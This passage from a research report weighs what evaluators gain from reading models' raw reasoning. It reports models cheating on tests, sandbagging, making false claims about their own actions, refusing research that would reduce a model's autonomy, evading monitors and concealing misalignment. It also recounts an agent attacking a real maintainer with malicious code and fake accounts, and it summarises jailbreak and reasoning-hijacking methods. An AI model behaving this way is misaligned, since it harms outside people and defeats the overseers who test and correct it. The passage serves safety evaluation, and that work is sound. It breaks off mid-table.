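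A second risk is that the reasoning itself may contain what the attacker wants. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open-weight models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the researchers judged only the final answers, more reasoning generally helped models ignore planted instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. But when the researchers looked for unsafe content in the reasoning, more reasoning made the results worse. On the same kind of test, the score of a 14-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek R1 series fell from about 90% to below 20%.

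Part of the explanation is probability. If each token has a probability of at least *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token in *L* tokens is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues accept that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. A password in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a planted instruction that the model mentions and then ignores may do no damage. They did not test whether reading the reasoning helps someone design a better attack, which is the main question for red-teaming.

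The evidence does not strongly favor hiding reasoning from everyone. H-CoT transferred from one model to another that displayed no reasoning, and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking never needed to see the reasoning. It is still reasonable to hide reasoning from the public, because even a modest gain in attack success rate matters when anyone can use it. The case for hiding it from vetted testers is much weaker, since OpenAI could give UK AISI access to its monitors' reasoning without giving it to attackers.

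### What outputs reveal and what they miss

A tester who sees only outputs can find an attack if its success appears in an answer or action and the tester can make enough attempts. The second condition is easier to meet when failed attempts differ from one another, as in the work of Tan and colleagues, or when the tester can measure something relevant from outside, such as the length of the reasoning.

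Attacks on agents often leave visible results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought could not be exploited. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and bypassed the protections in about half of its attempts. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and does not mention reasoning among the things CAISI used. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker can also trigger harmful tool calls during hidden reasoning, but a tester who runs the tools can log those calls.

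Testers who see only outputs are more likely to miss attacks that need several changes at once, because every incomplete version may produce the same refusal. They are also more likely to miss attacks that rarely work. If an attack succeeds once in 200 tries, a tester would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed once, and most would stop long before that. A tester who could read the raw reasoning might see in the first few refusals that the model was close to agreeing, which would be a reason to continue. Output-only testers are also likely to miss attacks that imitate a model's particular way of reasoning, unless a related model displays something similar. And they cannot see harmful content that stays inside the reasoning behind a harmless answer, which Panfilov and colleagues showed was possible with Claude Opus 4.8.

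Testers who see only a model's outputs may also misread good behavior. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The model had reason to believe that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities, but it still answered almost every question correctly. Apollo could also read the reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found at least moderate signs that the model recognized an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. OpenAI acknowledges that this complicates the reassuring result. Similarly, a model may refuse a jailbreak attempt because it suspects a test, even though the same attack might work if it believed the request was real. A tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether this happened.

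## Explaining why a model failed

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, gives AI agents long programming and research tasks. In one task, the agent receives a small language model with shuffled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) and has to restore the model's performance. Suppose the agent submits a model that works no better than before. The agent scores zero, and a tester wants to know why.

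An agent may fail a test because the task is too hard, because it objected to the task and did little work on it, or because it was sandbagging. The test itself may also be broken, for example because the task assumes a tool that the agent lacks. The tester needs to know which explanation is right, because a developer who mistakes sandbagging or a broken test for inability may release a model that is more capable than its scores suggest.

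| Explanation | What a tester can check from outputs | What raw reasoning may add |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent still fails with more attempts, a larger budget and different tools | Genuine attempts, and the step where they go wrong |
| Refusal | The agent does the same work when the stated purpose changes | An objection to the task |
| Sandbagging | Scores fall when the agent has reason to think a high score will cost it something | A plan to do badly, or a good solution that the agent leaves out |
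| Broken test | Other models fail too, and a person who tries the task meets the same obstacle | A remark about a missing file or an unclear instruction |

The checks in the middle column take many runs, and their results can fit more than one explanation. A single passage of reasoning, if it is faithful, can sometimes show which explanation is correct.

### Refusal or sabotage

Testers can often explain an open refusal without seeing the model's reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage by four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether the model worked alone. The purpose generally explained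 the refusals. For example, the two models often refused to help with research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

Sabotage is harder to rule out, because an agent can appear to cooperate while doing poor work. An automated grader flagged some runs as possible sabotage, but the researchers checked a subset by hand and found only false alarms. They could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5, so they had to judge from GPT-5's work and messages whether its mistakes were deliberate. The evidence against sabotage is therefore weaker for GPT-5. The researchers also warn that any of the models might sabotage research only when confident it would not be noticed.

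### Cheating and the time horizon

METR summarizes an agent's ability as a time horizon. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then has the agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the agent can work for two hours.

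METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025 and estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. The model had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 30 minutes, so its success rate fell gradually as tasks got longer. When the decline is this gradual, a few results on the longest tasks can change the horizon estimate a lot.

To check whether faulty tasks had lowered the score, METR read failed runs from an earlier version of the model. It found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed abilities the agent did not have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR notes that this procedure is biased because METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed.

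Successful runs can need explaining too, because the model may have cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR confirmed 14 of them by hand. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's time horizon by about an hour. METR examined readable reasoning in only 81 transcripts, some of them from other tests, so it must have caught most of this cheating from the model's actions.

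Raw reasoning can show whether a model knew it was cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating. In related work, METR concluded that models knew such behavior went against the user's intentions and did it anyway. Someone who saw only the code might have thought that the model had misread an instruction in some of these cases.

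The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

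| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

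METR had access to the model's raw reasoning but could not have determined from it which row to use. The reasoning may show that the model cheated and knew it was cheating, but it usually cannot show whether the model would have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. To learn that, a tester has to remove the shortcut and run the task again. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

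### Looking for sandbagging

Reading the reasoning helped METR most in checking for sandbagging, because a deliberately poor attempt can look just like an honest one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR ran a monitor based on o4-mini over 789 runs by GPT-5 and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning and found that the model sometimes recognized a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was taking. It correctly identified the shuffled-embeddings task as METR's in one run, but named the wrong test or organization in others.

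For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had much less to read. It used a monitor to look for sandbagging in 51 transcripts and read another 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier METR trial, the GPT-5 monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

These numbers give a rough limit on what METR could have missed. If a share *f* of runs contained sandbagging that was visible in the reasoning, the chance of the monitor catching none of it in 51 runs is (1 − 0.79*f*)^51. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 7%. The result would therefore be very unlikely if one run in five contained visible sandbagging, but it is quite compatible with one in 30. The calculation treats the runs as independent and assumes that real sandbagging is as easy to spot as artificial sandbagging. Only 31 of the 51 transcripts came from the research tasks that METR uses to measure ability.

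METR calls its own evidence weak. It concluded that significant sandbagging was unlikely partly because the scores fitted the trend and partly because OpenAI said it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

The transcripts also contained odd vocabulary. While choosing among solutions to programming problems, the model wrote that some might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR had seen similar language in GPT-5 and found limited evidence that it was rarer in the newer model. A reader can guess the meaning from context, but more such terms would add to the problems that garbled reasoning can cause for a monitor.

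The reasoning was also useful when the model passed a test. In one scenario, the model could let an executive die by canceling the emergency services. It did not do so in any of ten runs, but in at least one it considered the option before rejecting it. A tester who saw only the actions could not tell whether the model had rejected the harmful option or never thought of it.

### Models that recognize a test

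Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. It complicates every explanation in the first table, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Testers mostly measure this awareness by counting remarks in the raw reasoning about being tested.

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* separates two kinds of awareness. In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how the environment would be graded or what behavior it would reward. In 14%, it recognized a test of alignment, meaning whether it would behave honestly or ethically. Apollo Research used o3 to label the samples and counted any sample with at least one such remark.

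Apollo first reported that GPT-5 was less likely to say it was being tested when it acted deceptively, which suggested that the model behaved better when it recognized a test. Apollo then improved its labeling and withdrew that interpretation. The pattern came from differences between test environments. If an artificial-looking test rarely leads a model to deceive and a realistic one often does, pooling their results would link awareness with honesty even if awareness had no effect in either test.

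Within most environments, Apollo found no significant relationship between GPT-5 mentioning alignment testing and breaking the rules. In one environment, the model mentioned alignment testing more often when it broke the rules, apparently because it reasoned longer about the ethical conflict. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better on its tests than elsewhere. A tester who saw only the model's outputs, and not its reasoning, could not have tested for this relationship.

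By early 2026, stated awareness of being tested had become common enough to prevent evaluators from reaching a conclusion about a model's alignment. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

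Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of alignment testing in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The model may have become worse at recognizing tests, which would make its behavior in them better evidence than before. Or it may recognize them as often but mention it less. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's system card raises the second possibility.

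METR's observations make the first explanation harder to accept on its own. In its tests of the same model, METR saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. It also learned from OpenAI of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. But METR's tests measured ability, and a model could recognize them more easily than Apollo's.

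METR nevertheless found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer such problems, because the model might have learned to evade detection. This argument holds only if OpenAI did not reward or penalize the reasoning itself during training.

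A tester can also measure awareness without relying on the model to mention it. Souly and colleagues gave models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from an evaluation. On ordinary coding work, the models could barely distinguish the researchers' simulations from real use, and the best model was right 62% of the time. The models recognized the sabotage scenarios more easily. A model that identified tests well when asked but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning would fit the second explanation. This method requires only the model's answers, though the model could answer dishonestly.

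### Diagnosing o3 from the outside

In April 2025, the research nonprofit Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3. It had studied the model through conversations, without seeing the raw reasoning. The model often said it had taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop. When users challenged these claims, it made up more to defend them.

Transluce could establish that the claims were false without seeing the model's reasoning, because it knew which tools the model had. It also found the problem more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other GPT models. The cause was harder to identify. One of Transluce's hypotheses was that the model no longer had its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it might have made up a plausible account. Other hypotheses involved training that rewarded correct answers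 regardless of how the model reached them. Conversations alone were not enough to determine which hypotheses were correct.

OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents either the model's actions or its internal reasoning, but an outsider can check only claims about actions. OpenAI's reasoning monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses to a representative set of conversations and about 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of examples, the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct.

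OpenAI could also act on a suspected cause. During training, it gave GPT-5 impossible tasks and broken tools and rewarded it for admitting it could not finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training, because the two models differ in other ways.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

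The UK AI Security Institute had much better access when it investigated an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

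Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", so one possible explanation was that it mistakenly believed everyone involved was part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation, with full raw reasoning from every model they analyzed.

On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

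After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have done better partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions just in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

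The raw reasoning added information about what the models considered before they attacked. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, often followed by a statement that the target was simulated. The other runs contained no such reasoning. A tester who saw only the outputs would see the same attack in both cases, but a developer might fix them differently, by teaching the model to consider harm in one case and correcting its mistaken conclusion that the target is simulated in the other.

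Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. Every such argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack. They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning.

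Much of this diagnosis relied on the model's outputs rather than its raw reasoning. The researchers found the gap between answers and actions this way, and they used the model's answers to direct questions to count invalid arguments. A preliminary look at the reasoning showed similar patterns. A tester who sees only outputs could repeat much of the study, but would need permission to run the models with their cybersecurity safeguards off, as the institute did.

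The replay's findings are limited because models may recognize that it is a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it did so too often. The other models may also have attacked partly because they correctly suspected that nobody was real. The researchers still recommend treating bad behavior in such cases as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had also claimed that the real people in the original incident weren't real.

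### How far the reasoning can be trusted

All these diagnoses assume that a model's written reasoning at least partly reflects why it acted as it did. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this assumption by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored. They did so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

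METR replied in August 2025 by studying clues that a model could use only by reasoning about them in writing. A model can use a simple clue without written reasoning, so it doesn't have to mention the clue. With the harder clues, according to METR's summary, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used the clue.

The two results are compatible because Anthropic measured whether a model mentions everything that influenced it, while METR measured whether a monitor can detect one particular influence. The reasoning is more useful to a tester when the suspected behavior requires the model to do more of its reasoning in writing. A model could choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question without leaving any trace in the text. Making the ruin of a long software project look accidental would probably take planning, some of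 which would probably appear there.

Newer results mostly support METR. In April 2026, OpenAI added 13 evaluations in 24 environments to its GPT-5 system card. They tested whether a monitor could infer safety-relevant facts about a model's behavior. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 was poor at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. This is mildly reassuring, because a model with little control over its reasoning would have trouble keeping a plan out of it.

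The Mythos 5 replay shows a problem that neither side of the 2025 debate measured. The model openly described the attack in its reasoning, but gave bad reasons for thinking it was harmless. Apollo had seen something similar in GPT-5, which invented a backup refrigerator to justify a false temperature reading. In other cases, Apollo found such rationalizations alongside passages in which the model recognized that it was being deceptive. A tester who accepted the stated reasons would record an honest mistake in each case. Testers therefore have to check the reasons against the evidence the model had, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. Even they could not determine why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, because that would require detailed information about its training.

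## Noticing that a safeguard has been breached

A breach is any failure of a safeguard, whether or not anyone notices it. Testers can diagnose the failure only after someone has noticed it. The chance of noticing depends largely on whether the evidence appears in the answer, in the model's actions, or only in its raw reasoning.

### Where the evidence appears

Some breaches are visible in the answer, as when a model writes out instructions it should have refused to give. Any API user can read such an answer but may not recognize the problem. Croft's *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* describes a red-teaming contest in which one target was a medical assistant. Contestants had to make it recommend lethal doses of certain drugs in language that sounded clinically normal. A tester without medical knowledge could read the whole answer and see nothing wrong.

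Other breaches appear only in actions. When Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, the evidence was in the log of the agent's actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls, so a model that refuses in conversation may still make a forbidden call. Testers need to record the calls as well as the replies. Even then, they may not see the cause. For example, Panfilov and colleagues got a model to act on a malicious instruction carried in an encrypted reasoning block, which the user could not read.

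A breach is confined to the reasoning if the raw reasoning contains material or a plan that a safeguard should have prevented, but the answer and actions show no sign of it. A tester with output-only access cannot notice such a breach.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, sort cases in a similar way. They score the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe), and count a text as unsafe if it scores at least 4 on any principle. Each case therefore falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the reasoning, the answer, both or neither is unsafe.

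| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe reasoning** | Safe | Escape |
| **Unsafe reasoning** | Leak | Unsafe |

A leak is a breach confined to the reasoning, as long as no harmful action follows. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell a leak from a safe case. They also cannot tell whether an unsafe answer is an escape or whether the reasoning was unsafe too.

### Whether unseen text counts

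It is debatable whether harmful text that no user sees is a breach. The argument against counting it is that safeguards on dangerous information are meant to keep that information from people who might use it. On this view, the safeguard has worked if the model works through a dangerous request but refuses it, and nobody outside the company reads the reasoning.

Developers also leave room for such reasoning on purpose, because penalizing what a model writes in its chain of thought could teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the model's chain of thought as "a private space where it can think whatever it wants". This freedom may also benefit users, because a model that never considers several readings of an ambiguous request, including harmful ones, will refuse too many harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with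 Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that a model should be able to consider these readings before giving the most helpful safe answer.

However, hidden reasoning may not stay hidden. Li, Hou and colleagues point out that a refusal no longer contains the risk if someone can see the reasoning, software logs it, or it passes to other tools. Panfilov and colleagues read reasoning that three companies had encrypted. Ignoring leaks would also discard useful information about near misses, in which the model produced harmful material and only its last step prevented disclosure.

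Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of text. Dangerous information that only the provider can read is a near miss, and it becomes a breach once an outsider can get it. A plan to deceive or harm the user is more worrying, because the model may act on it later in the same task regardless of who can read it. Testers could avoid much of this dispute by counting leaks separately from other breaches, but they need the raw reasoning to count them.

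### Harmful reasoning behind clean answers

The contest with the medical assistant was the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge, run by Gray Swan, a company that holds public red-teaming competitions. Its main aim was to make eight anonymized models plan harm in their reasoning, even if their visible text stayed harmless. Contestants could hide instructions in material the model would read, write a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives from the business using it), add a fragment to a harmless system prompt, or draw out prohibited knowledge in pieces. An attack passed only if a panel of judges found that it worked in every test case for the chosen behavior. Of 64,844 submissions, 4,389 passed, or about 6.8%.

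This figure does not measure how often models hide harmful plans behind clean answers. Some targets, including the lethal doses, required a harmful answer, and Croft does not separate those successes from the rest. The rate also depends on the contestants' skill and persistence. Some of the malicious system prompts told the model to scheme against users, so a harmful plan in the reasoning may show only that the model followed instructions.

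The contest is better evidence that attackers can steer reasoning and answers separately. Contestants got harmful reasoning with a harmless answer, and harmless reasoning with a harmful answer. In one role-play, the model kept concluding in its reasoning that it should stop, but continued making threats in its answer. Getting a model to plan in depth without writing the plan down was much harder, and many successful attacks left a plain description of the harm in the reasoning. Gray Swan showed contestants this reasoning. A tester attacking the same models through an ordinary commercial API might have produced the same plan without seeing it, and recorded a refusal.

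Studies of open-weight models can measure the gap directly. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate the safety of the reasoning and answers of DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled version, R1-70b. The table gives the percentage of texts rated safe.

| Test | R1 answers | R1 reasoning | R1-70b answers | R1-70b reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
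| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

These percentages set a minimum for the share of leaks. The safe rate for answers minus the safe rate for reasoning equals the share of leaks minus the share of escapes, so the share of leaks must be at least as large as that difference. For R1 under jailbreaks, the difference is 14.3% of all prompts. Only 33.2% of the answers were safe, so at least 43% of the safe answers came after unsafe reasoning. For the requests that break laws or policies, the same calculation gives at least 6%.

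These cases vary in seriousness. In some, R1 described harmful techniques before noticing the problem and refusing. In others, it recognized the risk early, looked for a safer way to help, and mentioned some general information along the way. GPT-4o's safe-or-unsafe verdict does not distinguish between the two kinds of case.

Other studies suggest that leaks are uncommon outside such attacks. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer as unlikely. In *Addressing Over-Refusal*, the reasoning of four models stayed largely safe on most prompts, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too. Li, Hou and colleagues tested 15 models on 41,000 prompts each. Every model's reasoning scored worse on average than its answers, but by at most 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Severe failures were concentrated in three models with 7 billion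 parameters or fewer.

Their results for commercial models may understate the difference. The 15 models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose providers usually return summaries of the reasoning, so the researchers probably scored summaries, not raw reasoning. A summarizer that removes unsafe content would make the reasoning look safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the largest difference of any model tested.

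A model can also recognize in its reasoning that a request is harmful and still give a harmful answer. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "self-jailbreak". They gave open-weight models 2,000 prompts from a jailbreak dataset and checked whether the reasoning had identified the risk. Self-jailbreak accounted for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers. Each of five models decided, in more than half of its self-jailbreaks, that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable. In most of the rest, the model persuaded itself that the user had a harmless purpose.

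A tester who sees only the output can catch these failures, because the harmful material appears in the answer. They matter more for someone reading the reasoning, who might see the model identify a danger and assume it went on to refuse.

For a named commercial model that hides its reasoning, the clearest evidence is a single demonstration by Panfilov and colleagues, which began with a benchmark question about car theft. Claude Opus 4.8's visible answer contained only advice for manufacturers, but the recovered reasoning discussed which cars are easy to steal and why. The decoded text may contain errors, the subject is fairly mild, and the reasoning treated the request as a legitimate security question. The example shows that a clean answer from this model can follow reasoning that a safeguard would normally keep from the user, but not how often this happens.

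### What monitors catch with and without the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) compared two monitors during the training of an OpenAI reasoning model. The model was learning to write code that passed a set of tests, and it had found that it could cheat by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the program skip tests. Both monitors used GPT-4o. One saw only the model's tool calls and final outputs, while the other also saw its reasoning.

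| What the monitor saw | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Out of 100 cases of cheating, the monitor without the reasoning would miss 40 and the monitor with it would miss five. The precision figures are rough, because the researchers counted only these two cheats as correct flags, although the monitors were looking for any kind of misbehavior. Still, the two monitors' precision figures are close, so the one with the reasoning did not get its higher recall simply by flagging many more harmless runs.

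This comparison covers two simple ways of cheating by one model. OpenAI's work of December 2025 covers many more behaviors. It introduced the 13 evaluations that later appeared in GPT-5's system card. They fall into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can find evidence that the change affected the model's behavior.
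- Process tests use problems with only a few valid routes to a solution. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests concern something that researchers can measure reliably in the result, such as whether a program cheated. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

The evaluations use a metric called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its basic form:

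g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. A monitor that gets 90% of both harmful and harmless cases right scores 0.81.

A score of 0.48 could come from a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, or the other way around, so the score alone does not determine recall. But because specificity cannot exceed 1, recall must be at least as high as the score in this basic form.

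Reading a model's reasoning also helped monitors with models other than GPT-5. OpenAI tested its own models and three from other developers that showed their full reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In almost every setting, monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. The exceptions included a test of whether a model's reasoning revealed that it was trying to please the user, on which monitors did very poorly. Giving a monitor more time to think improved its results, but they improved faster when it could read the model's reasoning. A tester who can't see the reasoning therefore cannot count on a more powerful monitor to make up for its absence.

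OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything questionable. This helped most when the monitor could read the model's reasoning in response, and less when it saw only the new answers, which suggests that the models were less open with users than in their reasoning. The results are preliminary, and direct questions did produce useful answers in the Mythos 5 replay. But outside testers usually see only the answers, which were less informative than the reasoning in OpenAI's tests.

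A monitor can miss problems even when it has the reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, 14 of them did best on prompts, worse on answers and worst on reasoning. The best model scored 86.1% on answers and 84.3% on reasoning, but an older one, WildGuard, scored 69.9% and 59.6%. The models were also poor at finding the passage that justified a verdict. The reasoning came from four small open-weight models, two of them modified to suppress refusals, so the scores may differ for reasoning from leading models.

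### How monitorability has changed

In April 2026, OpenAI released part of its test suite and promised to include monitorability results in future system cards for its leading reasoning models. It added results to the cards for o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as well as GPT-5's. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) explains why the company measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. If a model doing long multiplication doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it.

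*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a simpler measure, in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored well. The paper presents the measure as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models, because reasoning that is clear on a hard benchmark question may not be clear when the model has an incentive to hide something.

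OpenAI's later results are more concerning. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" compared with previous models.

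GPT-6 Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on this, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5's poor control was mildly reassuring, but that reassurance is much weaker for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The general decline is a separate finding that appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

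Lower monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or it may have misbehaved just as often while the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) was half as high. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions, which supports the first explanation. But it isn't possible to tell from the flag counts which explanation is right without knowing the monitor's recall for each model.

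### The arithmetic of a clean result

The same problem arises when a monitor flags nothing. The calculation for METR's 51 transcripts applies to any number of independent runs *n*, true breach rate *p* and recall *r*. The chance that the monitor catches no breaches is

(1 − *pr*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *pr*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *pr* is small, ln(1 − *pr*) is close to −*pr*, so

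*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*)

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 1% if recall is perfect and 2% if recall is 0.5. The table includes Baker and colleagues' recall figures for comparison.

| Recall | Upper bound after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
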